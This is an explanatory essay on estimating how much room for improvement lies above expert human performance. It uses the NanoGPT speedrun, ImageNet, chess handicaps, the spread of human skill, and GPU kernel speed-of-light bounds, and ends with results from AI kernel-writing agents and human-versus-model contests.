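| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 |

When extra effort stops helping, the cause may be a poor search rather than a lack of headroom. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the rest of the run, so running nearly nine times as long doubled the improvement. Muse Spark 1.1 removed 50 steps on the first day and only eight more in the next 2.7 days. Someone who had seen only Muse Spark's results might have put the limit at around 3,230 steps, more than 600 above the human claim. Prime Intellect found that most of the models came up with similar ideas, but the weaker ones often dropped an idea after a single noisy test.

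Selection can produce the opposite error. Prime Intellect usually started several runs per model and continued the best one beyond 24 hours if it looked promising, so the long runs probably improved more than an average run would have.

Even a very large search can stop far short of the best possible result. In May 2026, about 10,000 runs by AI agents, using 14,000 hours of processor time, cut the record on this track by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930 steps. By the time of the later experiment, someone had claimed 2,600. Prime Intellect observed that the agents in the May search were good at tuning and combining known methods but had trouble coming up with new ones. The search is therefore better evidence of how much tuning could still gain than of the total headroom.

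Adding staff has a different effect from adding time. Suppose people work separately and their employer keeps the best result. If their results follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before, even though a bell curve has no upper limit, so this kind of flattening is not evidence of a ceiling.

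### Human bottlenecks

People read slowly, hold little in mind at once and compare only a few options before they choose. These limits create headroom only if removing them would improve the result. An estimator can ask experts to log how many options they considered and how many cases they never opened, then pick some of the neglected cases at random, give them full attention and measure the improvement. The sample has to be random because experts already spend their time on the cases where they expect it to matter most.

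Image recognition is a well-studied example. In the ImageNet competition, where systems had to choose the right label from 1,000 categories, the reported human error rate was 5.1%, a figure based mainly on one trained person's results. A Microsoft system reached 4.94% in February 2015, and its successor reached 3.6% that December. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that most of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. Both are largely memory problems. The Microsoft system made more of its errors on pictures whose meaning depended on context, which people interpret well.

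Some errors would have remained even without the memory problem. In an analysis of a 2016 system with an error rate of 3.3%, only 43% of the errors were actual mistakes by the system. The rest came from wrong labels and from pictures with more than one reasonable answer. That puts the lowest achievable error rate near 1.9%, so the headroom above the human figure was about three percentage points rather than five.

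In the NanoGPT speedrun, an AI system called Station noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings. According to METR, people had missed this for months. Finding it may have taken only the patience to check something everyone assumed was working, rather than unusual skill. Fields with a lot of code, records or paperwork probably contain many such errors.

Faster thinking helps little when something else causes the delay. A farmer who could compare a million planting plans would still get only one harvest a year to learn from. The random sample guards against overestimating the benefit of faster thinking, because it measures whether extra attention changes the outcome.

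### Ratings and handicaps

Chess ratings are a precise measure of how often one player beats another. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula doesn't measure how close either player is to perfect play. Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the best humans could be 99% of the way to perfect play and programs 99.9%, and the programs might still win every time.

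Suppose each player in a simplified game makes 100 decisions, and one player gets 1% of them wrong while the other gets 0.1% wrong. The weaker player makes at least one mistake in 63% of games, and the stronger player in fewer than 10%. If a single mistake usually decides the game, the stronger player will have a much higher rating, even though the weaker player could improve only 1% of their decisions.

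Another way to measure the gap is to find the handicap that the weaker side needs for an even contest. In Alexander's account, when chess programs first overtook the best players, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead, and programs can now give about 2.4 pawns. He infers that the best human play is at least 2.4 pawns short of perfect, and uses the figure as one of several reference points for estimating the room left in forecasting. Progress from two pawns towards three has been somewhat slower than before, but Alexander thinks it is too early to call this a plateau.

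The match records fit the early part of this account. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½, without a handicap. In 2007 the program Rybka gave the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn in every game and won by 5½ to 2½. Ehlvest was well below the world champion's level, so a champion might still have beaten Rybka with the extra pawn. Neither match tests the figure of 2.4, which must depend on who the human is and how long each side has to think.

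People must be *at least* that far from perfect, because a program can overcome a handicap only if its opponent makes mistakes. The maximum possible handicap is harder to estimate. An AI model that Alexander consulted guessed three to five pawns, but he couldn't follow its reasoning and says he knows nothing about chess. A program that starts several pawns down would usually lose to perfect play, so it has to choose moves that people find difficult to answer. The largest handicap it can give depends partly on its skill at exploiting human weaknesses, as it does in tic-tac-toe against distracted opponents.

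Outside games, the handicap can be time, staff or better tools. A translation company could give its best translator an hour for a text, then a day, then a week, until readers rate the translator's version and the machine's equally. If the translator needs a week to match one hour of the machine's work, the company has measured the gap in time, a unit that matters to it. The method fails when the extra resource doesn't help. If the translator's version is no better after a week than after a day, the estimator has to try another handicap, such as adding a second translator.

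### The range of human ability

Skill varies more in some tasks than in others, and one way to measure the range is to count the distinguishable steps between a novice and a champion. In chess, a step could be 200 rating points, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 76% against the weaker one. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, puts beginners at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800, which makes ten steps. Tic-tac-toe has perhaps two or three steps before everybody draws.

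For work without ratings, someone estimating headroom can have judges compare pairs of results without knowing who produced them, or test the same people several times to separate skill from luck. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. AI Impacts suspected a similar spread in sales but had seen no data.

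A wide spread in human performance shows that the task rewards skill, at least up to the level of the best people, but not how much room is left above them. Checkers has many levels of skill between beginner and champion, yet Marion Tinsley hardly ever lost, so there was little room above him. There is far more room in mental arithmetic, where even the fastest people are much slower than an electronic calculator. The
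scores at the top of the range are more informative than its width. When many practitioners get the same best score, there is probably a ceiling just above them, although it may belong to the test rather than the task, as in the Mathematical Olympiad.

A dispute about the speed of AI progress has also centred on the width of the human range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that the difference between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between a mouse and a person. If so, AI that reached the ordinary human level might pass Einstein almost at once. AI Impacts replied that the human range is large compared with the space below it. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to improve from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800, and Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range.

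AI Impacts says it does not address how far possible ability extends above humans. It also warns against inferring much about this from the spread of human ability. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not it was easy to build something smarter. Similarly, random damage usually makes a machine worse, but the size of the drop doesn't show how hard it would be to improve the original design.

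In the earlier essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander accepts that mutations can explain why people differ, but doubts that they can explain why the difference looks so large next to the gap between people and mice. One possible explanation he considers is that, because brains did not evolve for chess, weak players use very little of their brain's power and play almost as badly as possible. The human range would then be wide because it starts near zero. But driving relies on vision and movement, which brains did evolve for, and it seemed to Alexander at the time that self-driving cars had also stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

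Alexander also suggests that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average stays within the human range for years. This can explain slow progress through that range, though he finds it surprising that the averages fall there so often. He thinks the best explanation is that humans are so far above other animals that even modest variation among them spans a wide range of ability.

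Training is a simpler explanation for part of the spread. A thousand years ago most people could not write, and schooling changed that without any change in the human brain. The gap between a novice and a chess champion comes partly from decades of practice, so some of it measures how much there is to learn.

The time machines take to cross the human range varies a lot between tasks. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for going from above-average to unbeatable play in limit hold'em poker, and four years for going from twice the human error rate to half of it in image classification. These durations depend on funding and on methods borrowed from other fields, as well as on the width of the range. More importantly, they don't measure the distance from the best humans to the ceiling. Researchers reached the ceiling in limit hold'em by essentially solving the game, whereas chess programs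 crossed the human range slowly and then improved far beyond it. For estimating headroom, human spread is most useful as a unit of measurement. For example, a system's lead of two steps over the champion is easier to interpret if we know that ten such steps separate the champion from a beginner.

### A worked estimate

The NanoGPT speedrun has enough data to combine three of these signs into an estimated range for the best possible training time under the existing rules and on the same processors. The human reference level is the field's accumulated record. The estimate starts from the 77.5-second result of June 2026, which already includes contributions from AI systems.

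The 20 improvements to the record up to January 2025 cut the time by an average of 13% each, and the next 56 cut it by 1.3% each, so the average gain shrank about tenfold. Another 56 records will bring the time down to about 72 seconds if the average gain shrinks tenfold again, or to 37 seconds if it stays at 1.3%. Both estimates cover only those 56 records, and the time might keep falling after that.

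Estimates based on returns to effort give a similar range. After the first day, Fable 5 removed about 91 steps each time its running time doubled. At that rate, a search starting from the human claim of 2,600 steps would remove about 910 steps, or 35%, over ten more doublings (about a thousand times the effort). If training time fell in proportion, it would be about 50 seconds. The May 2026 search, with 10,000 runs, removed only 2% of the steps, which would correspond to 76 seconds. Both figures come from the track that counts steps, so they exclude any gain from making each step faster.

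Human bottlenecks can't tell us how much headroom there is here, but they are evidence against the lowest estimates. Only about 36 people had contributed in almost two years, and for months they didn't notice that one setting had no effect. They have probably left other things unchecked.

Together, these signs suggest a best possible time of about 35 to 75 seconds, which is 3% to 55% below the current time. There is no particular reason to favour the midpoint. The two numerical ranges overlap, but this is weaker support than it seems because both are based on the same known methods. The 75-second end is much safer than the 35-second end, because both calculations extend the kinds of progress that contributors have already made, and a new kind could go further. Gundlach thinks that training could become several orders of magnitude more efficient before it levels off, particularly if the rules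 allow larger changes to the model's design. A time below 35 seconds would show that the range was too cautious, while a year of serious attempts without progress would be a reason to move the estimate towards 75.

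## GPU kernels: how far expert code is from the hardware limit

A kernel is a program that runs one computation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). With a calculator and two speeds from the GPU's data sheet, anyone can work out a useful lower bound on a kernel's running time in a few minutes. An expert's kernel can therefore be compared with a physical limit, which is rarely possible for skilled work. For example, nobody can calculate the shortest possible training time for a language model.

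### Moving data, tiling and fusing

A GPU has a large main memory and more than a hundred small processors that work in parallel, each with a little fast memory of its own. *Getting Memory-bound Kernels to Speed-of-Light*, by Guo, Zadouri and Dao, gives typical access times for the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip: a few nanoseconds for a processor's registers, its nearest storage; 10 to 20 nanoseconds for the memory shared within one processor; and about 400 nanoseconds for main memory. Main memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, and in the time it takes to deliver one byte, the chip can do about 300 of the additions and multiplications in a matrix multiplication. Much of the skill in writing kernels therefore lies in fetching each number from main memory as few times as possible.

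One way to do this is to fuse operations. Suppose a program adds two lists of numbers and then doubles the results. A simple version runs two kernels, and the second reads back the sums that the first wrote to main memory. A fused kernel doubles each sum while it is still in a register, so it moves three lists' worth of data (two in, one out) instead of five.

Tiling helps when a computation uses the same number many times. Multiplying two 4,096×4,096 matrices uses each entry in 4,096 products, and a kernel without tiling fetches the entry from main memory each time. A tiled kernel loads blocks of, say, 128×128 entries into fast memory and does all the work it can with them there, so it fetches each entry only 32 times.

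A compiler translates the programmer's code into the chip's instructions, assigns registers and removes redundant calculations. The compiler in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, also fuses simple neighbouring operations. An engineer who writes the kernel by hand chooses the tiles, decides which memory to put each one in, and times the transfers so that the next tile arrives while the processors work on the current one. They may also rearrange the mathematics so that it needs less data, which compilers seldom do.

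### The speed-of-light bound

A kernel can't finish before it has done its arithmetic, and it can't finish before it has moved its data. A perfect kernel does both at once, so the shortest possible time is the larger of the two:

*T*_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

The speed-of-light bound for a kernel is the time its arithmetic would take at the chip's peak rate or the time its data would take to move at peak memory bandwidth, whichever is longer. The bound comes from the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. NVIDIA's B200, a newer chip than the H100, can do 2.25 quadrillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and move 8 terabytes per second. The two times are equal when a kernel does about 280 operations for each byte it moves. Memory bandwidth limits kernels that do fewer operations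 per byte, and arithmetic speed limits those that do more.

The 4,096×4,096 matrix multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion, which take the B200 at least 61 microseconds. Its three matrices hold 101 megabytes of 16-bit numbers, which take 13 microseconds to move. Because the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, the lower bound is 61 microseconds even with faster memory.

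Softmax is a more typical kernel. It turns each row of a table into positive shares that add up to one, by taking the exponential of every entry and dividing by the row's total. Guo and colleagues tested it on the H100 with 16,384 rows of 131,072 four-byte numbers each. The kernel has to read this 8.6-gigabyte table once and write a result of the same size, so it moves at least 17.2 gigabytes. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, that takes at least 5.1 milliseconds. Five arithmetic operations per entry would take only about 0.2 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the kernel's speed.

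The hand-written kernel moved 3.01 terabytes per second, which works out to a run time of 5.7 milliseconds. Nobody could make it more than 11% faster on that chip. PyTorch's compiler produced a kernel that takes about 8.6 milliseconds because it reads the table twice, first to find each row's maximum and total and then to calculate the shares. The compiled kernel keeps the memory about as busy as the hand-written one does, so an engineer who looked only at how busy the memory was would wrongly conclude that the compiled kernel had almost no headroom.

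The hand-written version avoids the second read by keeping each row on the chip. A row takes 524 kilobytes, too much for one processor's shared memory, so four neighbouring processors each hold a quarter of it and exchange their partial results.

### Scoring a kernel against the bound

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) applies such bounds to 235 kernel-writing problems for the B200. The NVIDIA team used a language model to extract 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models for text, images, sound and video, then sampled a varied subset, which human experts and language models checked. The final problems consist of 94 single operations, 82 larger blocks that combine several operations, 33 problems that use low-precision number formats, and 26 from an existing benchmark of the kernels that run trained models. Most problems come in about 16 input sizes, because a kernel that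 is fast on long inputs may be slow on short ones.

The SOLAR program calculates the bounds by counting operations and bytes in the PyTorch version of each problem. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of bound in *SOLAR*: one treats every operation as a separate kernel, another assumes perfect fusion, and the third also allows for the limited size of the fast memory. They report that no measured time has been shorter than its bound. A shorter time would point to an error in the bound or the timing, and Lin and colleagues treat any such result as a reason for an audit.

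They convert each kernel's running time, *T*_k, into a SOL score:

*S* = 1 / (1 + (*T*_k − *T*_SOL) / (*T*_b − *T*_SOL)),

where *T*_b is the time of a fixed baseline. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 60 scores 0.83. It could run at most 60/50 = 1.2 times as fast.

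A score of 0.83 doesn't always leave so little room. Rearranging the formula gives the largest remaining speedup:

*T*_k / *T*_SOL = 1 + (1/*S* − 1)(*T*_b / *T*_SOL − 1).

If the baseline takes ten times as long as the bound instead of twice as long, a kernel with the same score could still run 2.8 times as fast. Lin and colleagues say that a score close to 1 indicates hardware-efficient execution, but this holds only when the baseline is reasonably fast. They reduce the problem by using fast baselines written by AI agents. They haven't published these baselines and may replace them, so scores from different releases may not be comparable. The score is convenient for averaging over many kernels, but the ratio *T*_k / *T*_SOL is a better measure of one kernel's headroom.

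Kernel writers more often report their speedup over PyTorch, which hardly predicts the distance from the bound. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between the two in a set of AI-written kernels. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the bound. Speedup depends heavily on how slow the original code was. Suppose one PyTorch version takes three times as long as its bound and another takes 100 times as long. Doubling the speed of the first leaves it at 1.5 times its bound, while making the second ten times as fast leaves it at ten times its bound.

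Lin and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between the SOL score and the share of the gap that a kernel had closed. This adds little evidence for the score, because its formula guarantees a close relationship. When the PyTorch version is the baseline, a kernel that has closed a fraction *f* of the gap scores 1/(2 − *f*).

### FlashAttention, a heavily tuned kernel

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or part of a word) use information from the others. The model calculates a score for every pair of tokens, applies softmax to each row of scores, and uses the results as weights in an average. With 8,192 tokens there are 67 million scores, which take up 134 megabytes as 16-bit numbers. A model repeats this calculation in many parallel copies called heads.

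A simple implementation writes the scores to main memory and reads them back, then does the same with the weights. For one head, that moves about 540 megabytes, which takes an H100 0.16 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.034 milliseconds if each token has 128 numbers per head, a common size. The inputs and outputs total only 8 megabytes, so a kernel that never stored the scores in main memory would have a bound almost five times lower.

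FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is such a kernel. It works through the scores in tiles and keeps a running maximum and a running total for each row. When a tile contains a score above the running maximum, the kernel rescales what it has added up so far, which gives the same final result as processing the whole row at once. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, FlashAttention made attention two to three times as fast as the standard PyTorch version.

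With the memory traffic gone, arithmetic limits the speed, so later versions of FlashAttention are designed to keep the arithmetic units busy. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second version reached only 35% of the H100's peak rate and the third reached 75%. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) reports that the fourth version reached 71% of peak on the B200. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, September 2026) reports a measured rate of 1,787 trillion operations per second on the B200, or 79% of peak.

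| Kernel | Chip | Best share of peak | Largest remaining speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 35% | 2.9x |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 75% | 1.3x |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 71% | 1.4x |
| Stashuk and colleagues | B200 | 79% | 1.3x |

The third version's techniques did not carry over fully to the B200 because NVIDIA had not sped up all parts of the chip equally. Each of the B200's processors does 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as the H100's, but still only 16 exponentials. For a tile of 128×128 scores, the matrix work and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. On the H100, the matrix work took twice as long as the exponentials, so it was easier to compute the exponentials during the matrix work without adding time. Zadouri and colleagues moved 10–25% of the exponentials to units that normally do multiplication and addition. They also skipped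 most of the rescaling steps.

The simple speed-of-light bound ignores the exponential units and the traffic between a processor and its shared memory, either of which can be the real limit. Zadouri and colleagues calculated that in the backward pass, which works out how a model should change during training, shared-memory traffic takes 3,328 cycles per tile and the matrix work takes 2,560, so a kernel that moved data this way could not exceed 77% of peak. They redesigned the transfers to reduce the traffic, and Stashuk and colleagues reduced it further.

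The table shows each kernel's best share of peak, reached on long inputs in the forward pass. The figures are lower when each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in most language models. Stashuk and colleagues measured the backward pass at 1,024 tokens and found that FlashAttention-4 reached 22% of the B200's peak and their own kernel 25%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a short input gives the kernel less work to overlap. Even so, a kernel that specialists have improved for four years probably has much more room for improvement on short inputs than its best figure suggests.

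### Code that nobody has tuned

Good code can fall far short of the hardware limit on a new chip, as FlashAttention-2 did at 35%. FlashAttention-3 raised that share to 75%, but then NVIDIA changed the hardware again. PyTorch's developers report that FlashAttention-3 did not work on the B200's generation of chips, which no longer have the matrix instructions it used. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a language that leaves more of the details to a compiler.

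Even on one chip, a kernel may perform much better on some inputs than on others. Guo and his co-authors tested Liger, another collection of hand-written kernels, on the same softmax task. It handled about 3 terabytes per second with rows of about 32,000 numbers, but only about 2 with rows twice as long, because the longer rows no longer fitted in the processors' fast memory and the overflow went to main memory. They say that speed-of-light performance requires tuning for each operation and sometimes for each input size. Few organisations will pay for that tuning unless they run the kernel a great deal.

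Completely untuned code can be slower by a factor of thousands. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, argue that, as transistors stop shrinking, computers will have to get most of their further speed from better software, algorithms and hardware design. Their best-known example is the multiplication of two 4,096×4,096 matrices on an ordinary multi-core processor. Tao Schardl, one of the co-authors, used the same example in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These are the timings from Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, with the later steps combined:

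| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over the row above | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8x | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1x | 0.014% |
| C with the loops reordered | 178 | 6.5x | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3x | 0.3% |
| All further tuning | 0.39 | 140x | 42% |

The first and last versions do essentially the same arithmetic, yet the last is about 53,000 times as fast. Reordering the loops, which changes only the order in which the program reads the matrices, made it 6.5 times as fast. Switching on the compiler's optimisations made it another 3.3 times as fast. Most of the rest came from the further tuning, which spreads the work over all the processor's cores, divides the matrices into tiles and uses instructions that handle several numbers at once. The last version could in principle still be made 2.4 times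 as fast.

The factor of 53,000 measures the gap between the simplest code and the fastest code the field has produced. It is not the headroom above experts, or even above most Python programmers, who would call a library that someone else has tuned. The gap matters for computations that no library covers, where the simplest code is often all there is.

The remaining room for improvement therefore varies widely. It is about 10% for softmax on a familiar chip and about 25–40% for attention on long inputs. It is larger for ordinary PyTorch code, since AI agents in *SOL-ExecBench* cut the typical distance from the bound by a factor of two to three without reaching it. Untuned code, or code written for an older chip, can leave room for much larger factors of improvement.

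The largest speedups don't always save the most time. Suppose attention takes 40% of a model's running time and an obscure kernel takes 0.5% (invented figures). Cutting the time for attention by a fifth saves 8% of the total, while making the obscure kernel ten times as fast saves less than half a percent. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep working on the famous kernels, and large speedups in neglected code will save much time overall only if tuning becomes easy enough to apply to hundreds of kernels at once.

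### What the bound leaves out

The speed-of-light bound applies to a specific list of operations, in a specific number format, on data with no known structure. A kernel that uses different operations or a different format, or exploits structure in the data, can run faster than the bound.

The bound of 61 microseconds for matrix multiplication assumes the textbook method. One application of Strassen's method would lower the arithmetic part of the bound by almost an eighth, before counting the extra additions. For attention, fusing the chain of separate kernels into one lowers the bound much more. Someone who had tuned each separate kernel perfectly would have seen no headroom, although the whole computation could still run almost five times as fast.

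Lower precision makes kernels faster because shorter numbers take less time to move and the chip does arithmetic on them faster. Shah and colleagues got close to 1,200 trillion operations per second from the H100 with 8-bit numbers, compared with 740 trillion with 16-bit numbers. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that 4-bit arithmetic made the forward pass up to 2.13 times as fast on the B200 for favourable input sizes. The softmax step then becomes the bottleneck, because 4-bit arithmetic speeds up only the matrix multiplications.

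These gains reduced accuracy, and so did part of the progress from 71% to 79% of peak. Stashuk and colleagues replaced the exact exponentials with an approximation that is faster to compute. In their tests without masking, the relative error of the output was about twice that of FlashAttention-4, and the error in one of the training gradients was about six times as large. Both kernels passed the accuracy check, so whether this counts as a faster kernel for the same task depends on how much error the user accepts.

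Exploiting structure in the data can save more time than any other change. SOLAR uses only the sizes of the tables, so it counts a multiplication by zero like any other. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a forum post by a programmer, points out that some calculations on a matrix with *n* rows take time proportional to *n*³ if the program treats every entry alike, but roughly proportional to *n* if nearly all entries are zero and the program skips them. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, the difference could approach a factor of a million, which no tuning of the original kernel could achieve.

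Power limits have the opposite effect and make the bound unattainable. The peak rate on the data sheet applies only at a certain clock speed, about 1,850 megahertz for the B200. Lin and colleagues lock the clock at 1,500 megahertz to make their timings repeatable, which lowers the peak arithmetic rate by 19%. A chip close to its power limit may slow down even more.

In one profile by Stashuk and colleagues, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all idle time would have made the kernel only 3.7% faster. Yet in their tests at a power limit of 750 watts, its estimated average speed was 1,128 trillion operations per second, about half the peak on the data sheet. The most likely explanation is that the chip had lowered its clock to save power, although the records don't establish the clock speed. If so, most of the apparent headroom was not available to any programmer,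 though a kernel that used less energy per operation might have recovered some of it by letting the clock run faster.

### Superoptimisation

An ordinary compiler applies a list of known improvements to a program, whereas superoptimisation searches for the shortest or fastest program that does the same thing. The search can therefore show how much headroom the original program leaves. Henry Massalin introduced the term in 1987 for a system that tried every possible sequence of instructions on a Motorola processor, starting with the shortest. For a function that reports whether a number is negative, zero or positive, it found a four-instruction program with no branches. This was the minimum for the instructions it covered, because the search had already ruled out everything shorter.

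Exhaustive search works only for tiny programs. With 100 possible instructions, there are 100 million sequences of four and 10²⁰ sequences of ten. A computer testing a billion sequences per second would need about 3,000 years to try every sequence of ten, and a GPU kernel can have thousands of instructions.

Later systems gave up the guarantee to handle longer programs. In 2013 Eric Schkufza, Rahul Sharma and Alex Aiken at Stanford University presented STOKE, which makes random changes to a program and mostly keeps the ones that help. On a multiplication routine used in cryptography, its code was 1.6 times as fast as the output of a standard compiler at a high optimisation setting and slightly faster than an expert's hand-written version. AlphaDev's search for short sorting programs was broadly similar.

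No method can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If one existed, it would reduce every program that runs forever without printing anything to the shortest endless loop. Checking for that loop would then show whether any program that prints nothing ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether programs stop. Kernels with fixed input sizes always stop, so Turing's proof doesn't rule out a perfect optimiser for them. The obstacle to building one is the number of candidate programs it would have to consider.

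For GPUs, researchers therefore search over larger choices than single instructions, such as which operations to fuse and how to divide the data into tiles. Mirage, a system from Carnegie Mellon University that does this, also has to check whether two kernels are equivalent. This is difficult because computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If equivalence meant identical output, a superoptimiser would have to reject FlashAttention as a replacement for standard attention. Mirage instead tests candidates on random inputs, using a form of whole-number arithmetic that has no rounding. This shows with high probability that the two formulas agree, but an engineer still has to check that the rounding errors are acceptable on real data.

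## GPU kernels: what AI systems have achieved and what would count as superhuman

AI agents can now write faster kernels than most engineers can, and on some inputs their kernels run faster than those in the best libraries. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and act on the results. Its search for faster code resembles superoptimisation, except that the model proposes the changes.

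### How the search works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a well-documented example. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code on Google's own AI chips, describes the method:

1. A programmer supplies a working program, instructions for the task, and an evaluator, which is a program that tests and scores candidates.
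2. The system picks earlier programs from a database and asks language models to modify them.
3. It compiles each new program, and the evaluator checks the output and scores the program, for example by its speed.
4. The best correct programs go into the database, which also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early. The next round starts from these programs.

Most of the proposals can fail without doing harm. Suppose a kernel takes 100 microseconds, and a round of 20 proposals contains 12 that give wrong answers, seven that are slower and one that takes 96 microseconds. The next round starts from the faster kernel, and 20 successive 4% reductions would bring the time down to about 44 microseconds. Kernels suit this method because a test run takes a fraction of a second and the results can be checked against the original program's.

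Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that its AI system made a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster by finding a better way to divide the matrices into smaller pieces. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of that time. The system also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster by changing low-level instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler.

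AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication result improved on a rule that experts had designed for everyday use, and its FlashAttention result improved mainly on a compiler's work. Neither result tested AlphaEvolve against a specialist who was trying to write the fastest possible kernel. The saving in labour may matter as much as the speed. According to Google DeepMind, kernel optimisation that used to take experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

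The same method has also produced results that only match human work. Slides published by LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, describe using AlphaEvolve to write rules for two compiler decisions: when to copy a function's code into the place that calls it, and which values to keep in registers. The first attempts did 33% and 0.55% worse than the existing rules, and the final ones came within about 0.2% of them. There may have been little left to gain, since engineers had refined the existing rules over many years, or the search may have been too short to find an improvement.

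### Contests with individual experts

One of the tasks in METR's RE-Bench was to write a faster kernel, and nine human experts attempted it. Wijk, Lin and colleagues report in *RE-Bench* that agents running on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models in 2024, each found a kernel faster than any the experts wrote. The best agent's kernel ran in 0.64 milliseconds and the best human's in 0.67, a difference of less than 5%.

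The agents succeeded by making many attempts. Across the seven tasks, they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the humans did. Most scored close to zero, but a few were very good, and the comparison counts the best one. The humans were machine learning experts, and many people in that field rarely write kernels. The result therefore shows that agents could outperform good researchers on one small kernel two years ago, but it is weak evidence of how agents compare with kernel specialists.

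A hiring exercise at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, allows a comparison with many more people. Hume says in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that more than 1,000 job applicants have taken it since early 2024. They receive a slow program for a simulated AI chip and try to reduce the number of clock cycles it needs. Applicants may use AI tools, as they would on the job. They originally had four hours.

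By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have done better by handing the whole exercise to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then outperformed almost all of them within the four hours. Hume made a harder version, with a limit of two hours, that started from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. According to Mintlify, which hosts documentation for the exercise, the original program took 147,734 cycles and the two-hour version started at 18,532. These are Hume's results on the harder version's simulated chip:

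| Solver | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | many hours | 2,164 |
| Best human within the limit | 2 hours | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with extra computing | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with improved software around it | many hours | 1,363 |

When Hume wrote, the fastest human solution without a time limit was still substantially better than any of Claude's. As in RE-Bench, a short limit favours the model, since applicants typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. The person with the best two-hour result relied heavily on an earlier Claude model, so the 1,790 cycles reflect a person and an AI system working together. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and Hume's figures don't show whether the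 best human is still ahead.

The table also shows that a search can easily look finished before it is. Running the same setup for nearly six times as long reduced the cycle count by only 6%, but better software around the same model then reduced it by another 8%. In the ordinary session, Opus 4.5 stopped because it concluded, as most applicants do, that memory bandwidth made further improvement impossible. It found a way around the bottleneck after Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, so its result of 1,790 cycles was partly due to a human hint. An agent's report that it has reached the limit is therefore weak evidence that it has.

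Familiarity with the problem also matters. Hume tried a replacement exercise about rearranging data on a chip, and Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. He suspects it could draw on the work of the many engineers who had struggled with similar problems. He then wrote puzzles for a tiny, unusual instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tested it on, and colleagues who had not designed the puzzles could still outperform it.

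In Anthropic's other published comparison, Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These are the company's own figures, and the task covers a whole training program rather than a single kernel.

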